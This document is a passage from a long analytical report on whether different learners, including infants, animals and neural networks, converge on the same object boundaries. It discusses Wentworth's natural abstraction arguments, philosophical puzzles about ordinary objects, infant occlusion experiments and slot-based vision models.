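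He claims that natural boundaries are sparse, meaning very few compared with all possible boundaries. Suppose a flower has a million cells and its natural units are nested, so that any two of them are either separate or one inside the other. Then it has at most 1,999,999 units, and 21 bits are enough to single one out, whereas an arbitrary set of cells takes a million bits to specify. With so few candidates, a rough gesture or badly drawn outline is enough to identify the flower, because the program can move to the nearest local minimum.

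The definition doesn't guarantee this sparseness. If every local minimum must have a lower value than all the boundaries that differ from it by one cell, then no two local minima can be one cell apart, but up to half of all possible sets of cells could still meet that condition. The number falls to two million only if the flower is built in levels, and real flowers are only roughly like that. A plant's veins run through both the stem and the petals, so the vein system overlaps the petals without either containing the other. Sparseness therefore depends on how matter is arranged, which has to be checked.

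The reader then raised "the flower except for one cell". Wentworth accepted this as odd but well defined, since a person could keep track of it over time. He didn't need to, because the flower with the cell and the flower without it are too similar to both be local minima: they differ by only one cell. Leaving out the cell also breaks up structure that continues from it into its neighbours, and putting it back shortens the summary. Being able to keep track of something is a much weaker test, since a person could also keep track of the north half of a flower by tying a thread round it.

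Of Marr's examples, the head does better than the nose under the stricter test. A boundary through the neck cuts through less tissue than one through the skull or the shoulders, so less of the body's lasting structure continues across it, and the head is a reasonable candidate. A nose has no narrow place at its base, and moving the boundary from there towards the tip always cuts through less tissue. Yet people everywhere talk about noses. The reader who proposed the flower without one cell also raised a similar case, the seat of a chair moulded from one piece of plastic. Wentworth tentatively answered that the chair is the natural object and that people keep track of the seat by its position on the chair. That seems right for noses too, but it means that many of the parts people ordinarily talk about are defined by shape or use and not by any boundary in the matter.

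### Choosing a level

The existence of several levels raises the question of whether any is privileged. Critics of the hypothesis point out that even the entropy of a gas depends on how finely physicists divide its possible states into cells. This dependence is harmless, because dividing every cell into smaller cells of equal size raises the entropy of all large-scale states by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged. The choice of which large-scale quantities to describe is more serious, because none of these quantities appear in the microscopic laws.

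Physicists often choose quantities whose future values they can predict from the present ones. For example, they can approximately predict the pressure and flow of water from the current pressure and flow at each place, without tracking individual molecules. They could not do the same for a random selection of molecules, because its behaviour depends on all the molecules left out.

Self-contained laws aren't enough, though. In the example of the four heated nodes from the argument about local interaction, the average temperatures of the two wrong pairs obey a simple law, just as those of the two true pairs do. A learner that used the wrong pairs could predict their averages perfectly, but the averages would soon be equal, leaving nothing more to predict. The true pairs are better because the difference between their averages lasts, and how long it needs to last depends on how far ahead the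 learner has to predict.

### The choice of far-away variables

Wentworth made a larger concession when he imagined a culture that did have a word for the north half of a flower. That half might get more sun, and so contain information about other things people care about. His approach would then apply directly to the north half. He wrote that the subjective part is choosing which far-away things to be interested in.

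The concession matters because the argument against bad boundaries relied on information about what lies outside them. Cutting a flower in half lengthens the summary because veins and cells continue into the other half, which now counts as far away. A learner with no interest in the other half can leave that information out, so the cut doesn't make its summary longer.

In the four-node example, an observer who reads every thermometer outside a boundary learns 0.2 bits about a true pair and 2.3 bits about a single node, so the pair is the better unit. If the observer reads only the thermometers on the other pair, they learn 0.1 bits about a single node and still learn 0.2 bits about its pair. Leaving a node out now reduces what the observer learns, so the pair is no longer a local minimum, although the heat flows exactly as before.

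The natural reply is that most learners are interested in many things. Wentworth expects information that is relevant in many places to be relevant to nearly any goal. But the information a learner needs still depends on how many things it cares about. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90% of the things a flower affects depend on its position and 1% depend on the state of its north half. A learner that cares about five of these things, chosen at random, will almost certainly need the position but has only a 5% chance of needing the north half. A learner that cares about 500 of them has a 99% chance of needing the north half as well.

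So learners with a few varied interests would agree on only the main facts, while learners with a great many would agree on nearly everything. But real interests aren't random samples. A beekeeper's interests all resemble one another, and two specialists could each have hundreds of interests and share hardly any. The reply is therefore strong for animals and machines that have to cope with a whole ordinary environment, but weak for those with narrow interests.

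People's purposes can also create boundaries that other learners then have reason to track. The edge of a plot of land may follow no feature of the soil, but once owners build fences along it and pay taxes according to it, anyone who wants to predict what happens there has to know where it runs. The edge's location began as a convention and became information relevant to distant things because enough people acted on it.

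### Rabbit parts and incars

Quine doubted that even shared words show that people divide the world in the same way. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to its undetached parts.

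This threatens convergence less than it seems to. The undetached parts of a rabbit are always where the rabbit is, so a learner that knows about the parts can work out the rabbit's position and posture, and a learner that knows the position and posture can work out roughly where the parts are. The theorems guarantee only this kind of translation, not agreement on how many things ran past. Describing a single rabbit is also only a little more economical than listing its parts, because a speaker can mention the parts' shared movement once instead of repeating it for each part.

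Other strange objects can exist only in certain places. An incar looks exactly like a car in a garage, but it can't leave the garage. As the car drives out, the incar shrinks at the doorway until it is gone, and an "outcar" grows on the other side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ordinary Objects* credits the example to the philosopher Eli Hirsch. Philosophers use incars, which almost nobody believes in, to ask what justifies believing in cars.

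Korman's *Strange Kinds, Familiar Kinds, and the Charge of Arbitrariness* sets out the argument that if no important difference separates a familiar kind from a strange one, it is arbitrary to accept one and reject the other. Some philosophers conclude that both exist. Eliminativists instead deny that many familiar objects exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* explains that this is a stronger claim than saying that such objects aren't fundamental.

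The philosopher John Hawthorne compared incars to islands, which seem to shrink as the tide rises. Korman replies that an island is still there under the water at high tide, whereas an incar stops existing even though its matter has only moved. He thinks this difference is important but doesn't try to prove that it is. He also warns against confusing an incar with an ordinary car that happens to be in a garage, since the ordinary car can drive away.

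The flower argument gives a reason to track cars rather than incars, which Korman leaves open. An incar's boundary stays in the garage while the matter moves out, so it needs a summary that includes every scratch and weld, like the boundary that did not follow the flower. Tracking the car avoids this, and a learner can still work out how much of the car is in the garage from the positions of the car and the garage.

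Similar reasoning applies to objects made of separate pieces. Korman contrasts the solar system with a supposed object made up of his nose and the Eiffel Tower. The solar system holds itself together, and physics gives it a boundary, because its members are the smallest group that contains the sun and whose main gravitational influences all come from within the group. His later book *Objects* rejects the "trog", a supposed object made up of a dog and a tree trunk. Neither the nose and tower nor the trog has a natural latent beyond a constant, since observing one piece gives almost no information about the other.

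Korman treats artefacts differently. He thinks a steel ball and a steel rod arranged in the shape of a letter "i" form a single thing only if somebody meant them to. On this view, whether they form an object depends on the maker's purpose, but that purpose also creates regularities that a learner with quite different purposes can find. For example, people who write an "i" put the dot above the stem, so a learner that has seen enough writing can predict one from the other.

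### Where beliefs about objects come from

Debunking arguments challenge belief in ordinary objects by explaining where the belief came from. *How to be an uncompromising revisionary ontologist* argues that evolution shaped people's beliefs about material objects independently of which objects exist. If people would have believed in cups whether or not cups existed, their belief is poor evidence that cups exist.

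Natural abstraction would block part of this debunking argument. If people pick out cups because the parts of a cup move together and carry information about each other, then their beliefs are not independent of the facts about cups. The psychologist Kellman similarly says that accurate perception of objects corresponds to what holds together in the physical world and where it separates. A debunker can accept all this and still deny that the parts make up a further object, the cup. No experiment on learners would settle that, because a learner would predict the same movements whether or not there is such an object.

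*Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense* (Hirsch 2005) argues that typical disputes of this sort are only verbal, in which case there may be nothing to settle. Hirsch imagines communities that each speak as one of the rival theories recommends, and concludes that each speaks the truth in its own language. One language could still be far more convenient than another. A community that spoke only of incars and outcars could describe a drive to work, but it would need an extra rule to say that the dent in the vanished incar now belongs to an outcar.

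Daniel Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) turns that convenience into a test of what is real. He proposes that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a full record, whether or not anybody has found that description. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to simple rules. Five switched-on squares in the right arrangement form a "glider", which reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares whose edges join up, a full record of 400 steps takes four million bits. If the grid contains only a glider, it can start in just 160,000 ways, so about 17 bits are enough to rebuild the record for someone who knows how gliders move.

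Dennett's test explains how a cup can be real without being fundamental, but it is too lenient to show that learners converge. An incar passes it, because describing the shrinking shape takes fewer bits than listing every occupied point in the garage. The car does better because the same description still works once it is on the road. Dennett also accepts that two observers may find different real patterns in the same data, one using a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few. Natural abstraction needs the further claim that one description is usually far better than the others.

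### Different senses

A learner's senses limit which regularities it can detect. Wentworth and Lorell accept this for many properties that adjectives describe, such as colour, texture, taste and felt warmth, which depend heavily on human sense organs. They doubt that "red" would be as natural a concept for someone blind from birth as for someone who can see. They expect learners to converge better on the concepts that nouns name, because things of one kind have so much in common that a learner would have to miss a lot of information to confuse two kinds.

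Their reasoning is about kinds, but it also applies to individual objects. A sighted person sees a cup's outline, a blind person feels its rim and handle, and a bat hears echoes from it. All three can work out roughly where the cup is and which way it faces. Position and shape affect light, touch and sound, while colour affects only light. Two minds with different senses are therefore more likely to share a concept of a cup's geometry and trajectory than of its colour.

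A change of sensors is more likely to alter an object's apparent extent than its apparent position. A robot vacuum cleaner that senses only the lowest ten centimetres of a room detects a table as four separate posts. If somebody pushes the table across the room, the posts stay the same distances apart, and the robot could learn that they move together. It would then have the same trajectory for the table as a robot that senses the whole room, but it would not detect the tabletop. If the legs of a second table were bolted to those of the first, it could not distinguish the pair from one long table with eight legs.

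An argument from physics suggests that observers will at least agree on positions. The physicist Wojciech Zurek proposed quantum Darwinism to explain how observers come to share one definite world although everything in it obeys quantum mechanics. An object's surroundings constantly pick up information about some of its properties, such as its position, and carry away many copies. Observers who intercept different copies reach the same answer without disturbing the object or one another. In this report's terms, position is redundant across pieces of the surrounding light.

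The number of copies is enormous. In a room lit at about 300 lux, which is fairly dim for an office, a cup reflects thousands of trillions of photons each second. An eye three metres away receives more than a billion of them, and over four million pupils would fit side by side at that distance. A single photon reveals very little, but more than a million reach the eye in a thousandth of a second.

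This gives observers grounds to agree about where surfaces are, but hardly any to agree about where objects end. Light carries as many copies of the handle's position as of anything else on the cup, and it carries information about the table just as accurately. The theory also has to start from a division of the world into systems and surroundings, which quantum mechanics doesn't provide. Some physicists base the division on space, treating each small region as a separate system. Wentworth makes the same assumption about which things are near each other, but for learners in general. This assumption gives observers a common set of small pieces, but they still have to decide which pieces belong together.

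### Human-scale data

If today's AI systems develop similar concepts, they may simply have learned a human way of dividing the world, which need not be the only sensible one. Vision models learn from photographs that people took of things they found interesting, using cameras designed around human eyesight. Language models learn from what people wrote about the same things.

The dispute has centred on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024), which holds that large neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts that the networks are becoming more alike, but argues that the mathematics concerns only which things tend to occur together in the data, so two networks could learn the same patterns without learning anything about what produces them.

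Models trained on scientific data give some idea of whether representations converge further from everyday life. Envisioning's glossary entry *Platonic representation hypothesis* summarises a December 2025 paper by Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues that compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. The better models had similar representations of inputs that resembled their training data. For inputs far from that data, most models produced representations that contained little information. This suggests that models converge only on inputs similar to those they were trained on. The study doesn't directly test whether models agree on boundaries, because it compared whole representations rather than divisions into objects.

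The objection seriously weakens the evidence from networks trained on photographs. A photographer who takes a picture of a cup usually puts the whole cup in the frame, near the middle and in focus. A network that learns to separate cups from tables may be relying on the photographer's judgement about what the object is, so agreement between two such networks doesn't show that they would agree without it. The objection is weaker against the physical argument, because the two halves of a cup move together regardless of who is filming or where the camera points.

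Critics also make a stronger claim, that even unlimited data from every scale would not produce a single set of concepts. Physicists' theories at different scales don't always turn smoothly into one another. For example, wave theory should give way to the simpler ray theory as the wavelength of light shrinks, but bright patterns appear in between that neither theory handles well on its own. A learner with data from all scales might therefore end up with a patchwork of models, each with its own objects.

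For a cup, the patches are at least very large. A ceramic surface is blurred at the scale of atoms, over something like a billionth of a metre. Any learner whose resolution is between a few billionths of a metre and about a centimetre can locate the cup's edge to within that resolution. The coarsest resolution in this range is millions of times worse than the finest, and most animals, cameras and robots that deal with cup-sized things fall well inside it.

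Wentworth's version of the hypothesis allows for some learners having no concept of a cup, just as people who have always lived on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. But his claim that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set requires more than agreement to within a margin of error. Two learners could place a cup's edge within a millimetre of each other and still disagree about whether the glaze is part of the cup.

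## Evidence from infants, animals and human observers

Adults might see a cup as separate from a table only because they know about cups. Young infants recognise few kinds of object, and newly hatched chicks have seen almost nothing. If they divide scenes as adults do, words and training can't be the whole explanation. Experiments can also show whether a learner relies on the fact that the parts of a solid object share information, move together, or interact locally.

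### Spelke's principles

Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, reviewed experiments with infants and proposed that they first perceive surfaces in three dimensions and then group them into objects according to four principles. Cohesion means that two points belong to the same object only if a path of connected surface points links them, where connected points are neighbours that stay neighbours as they move. Boundedness means that two points linked by such a path belong to the same object. Rigidity means that infants interpret objects as moving rigidly whenever they can. No action at a distance means that they interpret separated objects as moving independently whenever they can, so they take surfaces that move together to be joined unless a gap between them is visible.

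Cohesion and boundedness combine nearness with shared motion, and rigidity corresponds to the fixed geometry of the teacup model. The principle of no action at a distance applies the premise of local interaction in reverse. If things affect each other only by touching, then things that move together are probably touching. Shared information has only a partial counterpart, because infants use shared motion, which is one kind, but seem to ignore others, such as matching colours and aligned edges.

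Boundedness also excludes some things that the definition of a natural latent allows. The left half of a cup has its own natural latent, but under boundedness it isn't a separate object, because it is connected to the right half. The same rule excludes the incar, since the front of a car that is halfway out of a garage is still connected to the back.

But a cup and the table it stands on also count as one object under boundedness. Young infants seem to make this mistake. Three-month-olds treated two stationary, touching objects as one, even when the objects differed in colour, texture and shape. When one object moved against the other, infants of three to five months saw two, even though the objects stayed in contact. Other experiments suggest that infants can see differences in colour and alignment but don't use them to find boundaries. Adults do use them. Infants and adults therefore agree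 about objects that move separately but disagree about some objects at rest. The argument from shared motion would predict this pattern for a learner that relied mainly on motion.

Spelke accepts that the principles leave some boundaries undecided, such as the one between a horse and its rider when they move together. The principles still limit where a learner could draw boundaries later. For example, no object could consist of the horse's moving leg and the stationary ground beneath it.

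### A rod behind a block

The best-known evidence is from *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (Kellman and Spelke, 1983). The experimenters showed four-month-olds a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. Infants look less and less at a display they see repeatedly, and look longer again when something seems new. Once an infant's looking time had halved, the experimenters removed the block and showed a complete rod and a rod with a gap in the middle. An infant who had perceived the partly hidden rod as one connected object should look longer at the broken one.

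The experimenters varied what moved and what the hidden object looked like. The table gives the average increase in looking time, in seconds, when each test object first appeared. Each row describes 16 infants.

| What the infants saw first | Complete object | Broken object |
|---|---|---|
| Rod moving behind a still block | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Only the top of the rod moving | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Rod and block both still | 3.5 | 4.6 |
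| Triangle and block both still | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Block moving in front of a still rod | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Rod and block moving together | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| Rod and mismatched shape moving together behind a still block | 5.4 | 19.6 |

The infants apparently saw a connected object only when its visible ends moved together against a still block. For half of the infants who saw the rod move behind a still block, the rod was really two pieces that the apparatus moved in step. Those infants were therefore relying on a regularity that usually holds in the world but didn't hold in the display.

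When the rod and block moved together, infants looked about equally at both test objects. Kellman and Spelke suggest that the infants may have seen the rod and block as a single thing. Similarly, a learner can't use motion to separate a spoon from the cup it stands in until somebody stirs with the spoon.

In the last row, a black rod appeared above the block and a speckled red shape below it. The infants still looked longer at the broken version, which suggests that shared motion outweighed differences in colour and shape. Kellman and Spelke found no reliable difference between this result and the plain rod result. But the difference in looking time between the two test objects was only 14 seconds, compared with 32 for the plain rod, and groups of 16 may be too small to rule out some effect of appearance. The preference for the broken rod also came mostly from the first pair of test trials.

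Later experiments tested whether the effect depended on a particular movement or sense. *Infant perception of object unity from translatory motion in depth and vertical translation* (Kellman, Spelke and Short, 1986) found the effect when the rod moved up and down or towards and away from the infant. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke then put infants in a moving chair. When the rod stood still, its image moved across the infant's visual field, but infants didn't seem to see the rod as connected. When the rod moved with the chair so that its image stayed roughly in place, they did. Infants were therefore grouping surfaces by their movement through space, which is the same however the observer is moving.

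In another experiment, four-month-olds held a ring in each hand beneath a cloth. For some infants the rings were rigidly joined, and for others they moved independently. Infants who had held joined rings later looked longer at a display of separate rings, while the others looked longer at connected ones. *Effects of Motion and Figural Goodness on Haptic Object Perception in Infancy* (Streri and Spelke, 1989) found that infants perceived rigidly joined rings as one object even when the rings differed in material, weight, texture and shape.

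Infants used the same cue in sight and touch, which partly answers the objection that boundaries depend on the senses. But the results don't show that two independent learners converged. Spelke thinks a single mechanism probably receives information from both senses, and if so, the experiments tested the same way of grouping both times.

### Newborns and chicks

Newborns gave the opposite result. When Slater, Morison and colleagues repeated the rod experiment in 1990, newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had originally seen two pieces. They may not have been able to tell that the rod was behind the block. To test this, Slater, Johnson and colleagues (1994), in *The Role of Three-dimensional Depth Cues in Infants' Perception*, put the block 15 centimetres in front of the rod, but newborns still looked longer at the complete rod.

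In *Newborn Infant's Perception of Partly Occluded Objects*, Slater, Johnson and colleagues (1996) then shortened the block and added a dotted background that the rod covered and uncovered as it moved. The 16 newborns, 42 hours old on average, spent 66% of their looking time on the complete rod, and 13 of them looked at it longer than at the broken one. Another 22 babies were excluded because they fell asleep, cried or fussed too much, but the result agreed with the earlier studies.

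Newborns may not detect smooth common motion. The 1994 paper cited evidence that the brain mechanisms for detecting it mature at one to two months. Valenza, Leo and Simion (2006), in *Perceptual Completion in Newborn Human Infants*, used stroboscopic motion, in which an object appears at one position after another instead of gliding between them. Newborns averaging 72 hours old perceived the partly hidden object as connected. Valenza and Bulf (2011), in *Early development of object unity*, also found evidence of this ability at birth under suitable conditions.

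The newborn results support a limited version of the argument from sensors. Two learners watching the same rod can find different objects if one of them can't detect its motion. But when experimenters presented the motion in a form newborns could detect, the newborns grouped the rod's ends together, as older infants do. Newborns therefore seem to differ from older infants more because they lack information than because they prefer to divide a scene differently.

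Detecting motion may not be enough for infants to perceive a partly hidden object as connected. Johnson and Náñez (1995) showed two-month-olds a moving rod on a screen, partly hidden by a block, and found that they then looked equally at complete and broken rods. Johnson and Aslin used a shorter block and found that infants of the same age did perceive a connected rod. Spelke's principles don't depend on the size of the hidden gap, so the result suggests that the ability develops gradually. *Development of Perceptual Completion Originates in Information Acquisition* (Johnson, Davidow and colleagues, 2008) examined whether infants' eye movements and sensitivity to motion help explain this development. Both affect what an infant learns from the same scene.

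Chicks form attachments to things they see soon after hatching, a process called imprinting. Regolin and Vallortigara (1995), in *Perception of partly occluded objects by young chicks*, imprinted chicks on a partly hidden triangle. On their third day, the chicks consistently approached a complete triangle rather than a fragmented one. Lea, Slater and Ryan reported a similar result in 1996 for chicks that had seen a partly hidden rod.

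In this respect chicks resembled four-month-old humans more than newborn humans, possibly because chicks are more mature at birth and can soon walk and find food. But the chicks in the triangle experiment could have relied on the alignment of the triangle's sides across the gap rather than on motion. Alignment didn't help the four-month-olds who saw a stationary triangle, so chicks and humans may complete the same object for different reasons.

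### Learning to see after blindness

*Visual Parsing After Recovery From Blindness* (Ostrovsky, Meyers and colleagues, 2009) describes three people in India who gained sight after being blind from early in life. At first they had trouble separating overlapping shapes and often took regions of different colour or brightness for separate objects. They did much better when the objects moved. Months later, they could also correctly divide many still images into objects.

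With still images, the newly sighted adults and children split single objects at changes in colour and brightness. Three-month-olds made the opposite mistake, treating touching objects that differed in colour and texture as one object. Motion helped both groups pick out the ordinary objects. Because their errors without motion were so different, the evidence from both groups supports the premise about shared motion better than evidence from either would alone.

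But the participants had handled cups, chairs and tools for years, so they already knew that objects are solid, move as wholes and have edges. The study shows how they learned to find familiar objects with a new sense, but not whether a learner with no experience of touch would have picked out the same objects.

### Built-in principles or early learning

Kellman and Spelke suggested that infants may be born with a general conception of what an object is. This would explain how learning gets started. A child who can't yet pick out objects can't observe that they tend to have uniform colours and smooth outlines. If the child can first pick out objects by their motion, they can learn those regularities and later use them to pick out objects at rest.

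The timing of development fits this account. At five months, infants were undecided about whether a still, partly hidden shape continued behind a block, even when its visible parts matched in colour and their edges lined up. By seven months they treated it as connected. Children began to use mismatched colours and edges as evidence for two objects later, between seven months and two and a half years. This order would be surprising if people had a single inborn tendency to prefer simple shapes. *The development of contour processing*, a review, also suggests that motion may support the later use of nearness and aligned edges.

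Spelke notes that early principles tend to persist because they determine which things a child goes on to learn about. A learner that started with different principles might therefore learn different cues and never correct its original grouping. This complicates the case for natural abstraction, since agreement among adults could reflect a shared starting point as well as the structure of the world.

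Fränken, Lucas and colleagues, in *Modeling infant object perception as program induction*, question whether infants need a special system for objects. Their computer model takes ten images and converts each into a grid of codes describing what appears in each place. For each code, it maps where the code occurs, then searches for a program that predicts how the map will change. The programs can combine instructions for moving a map, keeping it still, finding the overlap of two maps and doing arithmetic. The search favours programs that are simple and fit the images.

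The team tested the model in eight small worlds based on infant experiments, including scenes in which one thing passed behind another. The model found programs that captured rigidity and the persistence of hidden objects. It could also describe a melting block, which keeps neither its size nor its shape, so it did not depend on the assumption that every object is rigid.

The model started with some helpful assumptions. One instruction moves an entire map without changing its shape, so rigid motion has a very short description. Moving only part of a map takes more instructions. The codes also largely determine which parts of an image belong together before the search for programs begins. In one example, a small block, a large block and the background each have their own code. This is closer to grouping by appearance, which young infants don't seem to do, than to using motion to find the boundary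 between two touching objects. The model is therefore better evidence that a general learner can acquire expectations about objects than that it can find object boundaries without help.

If infants learn to group matter by motion, each infant's experience gives some support to the case for natural abstraction. If the principle evolved instead, it still gives some support, because a poor way of dividing the world would probably have harmed the animals that inherited it. But a million infants who inherited the same principle provide much less independent evidence than a million learners who each discovered it.

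### Words for lumps of matter

Some of the best-known evidence that people divide the world differently comes from language. English grammar usually distinguishes countable things, such as two cups, from stuff, such as some wax, but Japanese nouns don't require this distinction. *A Cross-Linguistic Study of Early Word Meaning* (Imai and Gentner, 1997) tested whether this difference affects how children and adults understand new words.

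Researchers showed English and Japanese speakers an item, gave it an invented name, and asked which of two other items had the same name. One had the same shape but a different material, and the other had the same material but a different shape. When the named item was a complex object with distinct parts, both groups chose by shape. When it was a simple solid, such as a kidney-shaped piece of wax, English speakers still tended to choose by shape, but Japanese speakers did so much less.

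A Japanese speaker who takes the new word to mean "wax" can still see where the piece of wax ends and pick it up as a unit. In *Of Substance*, Li, Dunham and Carey (2009) replicated the difference between languages and extended it to Mandarin, but the difference disappeared in a task that didn't involve interpreting a noun. They concluded that English speakers had learned to expect an unfamiliar noun to name a countable object. The difference was therefore probably in how people interpreted words, not in how they perceived the objects and substances.

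Defenders of natural abstraction can still cite the agreement about complex objects. The difference between language groups was largest for uniform lumps, where the argument from persistent structure gives the least reason to prefer a whole to its pieces. But the experimenters varied the complexity of shapes, not the amount of information crossing a boundary, so this is an interpretation of the results rather than a test of the theory.

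### Outlines drawn on photographs

People who divide a scene at different levels of detail may draw different outlines that still fit into one hierarchy. The disagreement would be more serious if neither person's objects fitted inside the other's.

Martin, Fowlkes and colleagues (2001) at Berkeley asked people to divide photographs into pieces that each represented a distinct thing, and let them choose how many pieces to draw. Their way of comparing two outlines allows for differences in level. For each pixel, it takes the region R₁ that contains the pixel in one person's drawing and the region R₂ that contains it in the other's. The error is:

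the smaller of (share of R₁ outside R₂) and (share of R₂ outside R₁)

The measure penalises conflicting groupings but not differences in how finely people divide the image. Suppose one person draws a horse and rider as a single region of 100 pixels, while another gives 70 to the horse and 30 to the rider. Both smaller regions lie entirely within the larger one, so the error is zero at every pixel. Now suppose one person separates a cup from an equally large patch of table, while another puts the left halves of both in one region and the right halves in another. Each region then shares only half its area with either region in the other drawing, so the error is 0.5 at every pixel.

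By this measure, drawings of the same photograph were much more alike than drawings of different photographs. Martin and colleagues concluded that people divided scenes in largely consistent ways, and that when they differed, it was usually in how finely they divided them. This supports the claim that people share a hierarchy of candidate objects, even if they choose different levels of it.

The measure is lenient, however. A drawing that treats the whole photograph as one region, or every pixel as its own region, agrees perfectly with every other drawing, so the comparison is informative only when the drawings have roughly similar numbers of regions. The team also used a stricter version, which requires the same drawing to be the finer one throughout the picture. Neither version shows why people agree. They looked at photographs that other people had taken and were told to mark out things,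 so familiarity with those things could explain many of the boundaries.

### Planning and physical prediction

A person's purpose may affect which objects they represent without moving any boundary. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People Construct Simplified Mental Representations to Plan*, asked people to find routes through mazes containing several obstacles. Afterwards, people reported how aware they had been of each obstacle. According to the team's model, people represent the set of obstacles with the greatest value:

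value = quality of the resulting plan − cost of representing the obstacles

An obstacle on the obvious route is worth representing because overlooking it could force a long detour. Representing an obstacle in an unused corner takes mental effort without improving the plan. People's reports and memories generally matched the model's predictions, so the same obstacle could be prominent in their representation of one maze and nearly absent from their representation of another.

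This is good evidence that purpose affects which objects people keep in mind, but much weaker evidence that it determines where objects end. The model could include or omit an obstacle but couldn't join half of one to half of another, and the experimenters asked only about whole obstacles. If people had divided the mazes into units that cut across obstacles, the study would probably have missed it.

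Purpose may also affect how precisely people represent a boundary. *An Approximate Representation of Objects Underlies Physical Reasoning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people use a detailed shape to recognise an object and a coarser "body" to predict its movement. Computer game designers use a similar shortcut when they draw a detailed figure on the screen but detect collisions using a simple box around it.

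The researchers separated the two representations by using shapes with hollows. In one experiment, a moving shape stopped near another, which then moved away, and people rated how strongly they agreed that the first had caused the second to move. If people mentally fill in a hollow, a shape that stops near the bottom of it should seem closer to contact than it is on the screen. In another task, people pressed a key when they thought two shapes would collide. A third task tested whether people noticed changes inside or outside a filled-in hollow.

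Across the three tasks, people behaved as if they were using a body coarser than the object's exact outline but finer than its convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around the object. The team recruited 670 people in total. In the experiment on causes, they excluded 183 of 330 participants, mostly under rules set in advance for failed attention checks and constant answers. That is a large proportion, but the other tasks used different participants and supported the same conclusion.

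A person can therefore use two boundaries for the same cup. A coarse body might fill in some of the space inside the handle, while the detailed shape leaves it empty. This counts against the idea that a single exact boundary serves every purpose. But the two representations differ only over a few centimetres of empty space. Both describe one cup in about the same place, and in both, the whole cup is separate from the table.

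People can also use physical interactions to find objects they can't see. Little and Gureckis, in *A nonparametric model of object discovery*, showed people a pendulum whose string struck one or two pegs hidden behind a screen. People had to choose which of 165 holes in a board held pegs, without knowing how many pegs there were. The 367 people included in the analysis often missed the exact hole but did reliably better than chance, and their errors clustered around the correct positions.

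This bears on the premise that objects interact locally. The string's path reveals a peg's position but almost nothing about its colour, grain or internal structure, so different observers can recover much the same short summary. But the instructions told them to look for pegs. The experiment shows that people can use the effects of a known kind of object to agree on where it is, but leaves open whether they would have divided the hidden region into pegs without being told.

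### Shared ancestry and shared senses

The agreement between chicks and infants is not fully independent evidence. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated a little over 300 million years ago, but both groups inherited eyes and brain structures from earlier vertebrates. If their common ancestor already grouped surfaces in a particular way, its descendants could agree even if many other ways would have worked just as well. People who doubt natural abstraction would expect this agreement as much as those who believe in it, so it is weak evidence for either view.

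More distantly related animals provide a better comparison. Zylinski, Darmaillacq and Shashar (2012) placed cuttlefish on artificial backgrounds and observed their camouflage. The animals responded to broken circles much as they did to complete circles, but camouflaged themselves differently when the fragments were rotated or scattered. This suggests that cuttlefish join separated pieces of an outline. Their camera-like eyes evolved separately from those of vertebrates, so common ancestry is a less likely explanation for the similarity. But the experiment used still patterns, so it doesn't show that cuttlefish group matter by shared motion. They may also adjust their camouflage to outlines without representing a solid object that could move away.

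Humans, chicks and cuttlefish all see by light reflected from surfaces, move through space, and have to find food and avoid danger. Their agreement can't show what a learner would do if it received only chemical signals, watched a scene over centuries or never needed to predict what would move when pushed. Touch adds another sense, but the infants who felt the rings had the same kind of inherited brain as those who watched the rod.

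The experiments also test only the groupings that their designers thought of. Infants can look longer at a broken rod than at a complete one, but they can't point out a third possibility that no adult had considered. Kellman and Spelke partly addressed this in an experiment with a stationary rod. After infants had seen the rod behind a block, they were shown two short pieces separated by a gap bigger than the block, so that parts of the rod they had already seen were missing. The infants noticed the difference, which showed that they had been attending to the rod's visible ends. Together with the earlier results, this suggested that they had formed no definite view of what lay behind the block. The test still couldn't reveal every way they might have grouped the visible surfaces.

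## Evidence from vision models trained on rendered and filmed scenes

Humans, chicks and cuttlefish may divide scenes in similar ways partly because of what they inherited. A neural network has no biological inheritance, so if it learns to pick out objects such as cups and stones without anyone telling it what an object is, inheritance can't explain the agreement. But people choose the network's design, training task and images, and any of these choices can introduce a human idea of where objects end.

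### Redrawing a picture from slots

A slot model learns by redrawing images. One part of the network turns an image into a grid of features, and the slots then compete for those features over several rounds, each attracting the ones that fit what it already holds. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) compares this to k-means, a standard method for sorting data into a chosen number of clusters. Another part draws a partial picture from each slot, with a mask showing where the picture belongs, and combines the pictures into a whole image. Training adjusts the network to make that image more like the original. Researchers use the true outlines of objects only afterwards, to check whether each mask covers one object.

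This task rewards any way of dividing a picture that makes it easy to redraw. In a picture of plainly coloured shapes, dividing by object gives much the same result as dividing by colour, so success on such pictures doesn't show which of the two a model has learned.

Yang and Yang (2022) distinguished between the two possibilities in *Promising or Elusive?*. They trained more than 130 models, using four designs that learn without being given object outlines, on three sets of simple artificial images and three sets of real ones. Each image showed about two to six objects on a blank background, so the models didn't have to cope with clutter. A mask counted as correct if its overlap with the true object was more than half of the total area the two covered. All four designs did well on the artificial images and failed badly on the real ones.

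Yang and Yang then altered the real images to see what had caused the failure.

| Change to the real images | Effect on finding objects |
|---|---|
| Painting each object in its own average colour | Large improvement for almost all designs |
| Filling in the hollows in objects' outlines | Small improvement |
| Giving the objects in an image clearly different textures | Large improvement for almost all designs |
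| Making the objects in an image similar in size | Moderate improvement |
| All four changes together | As good as on artificial images |

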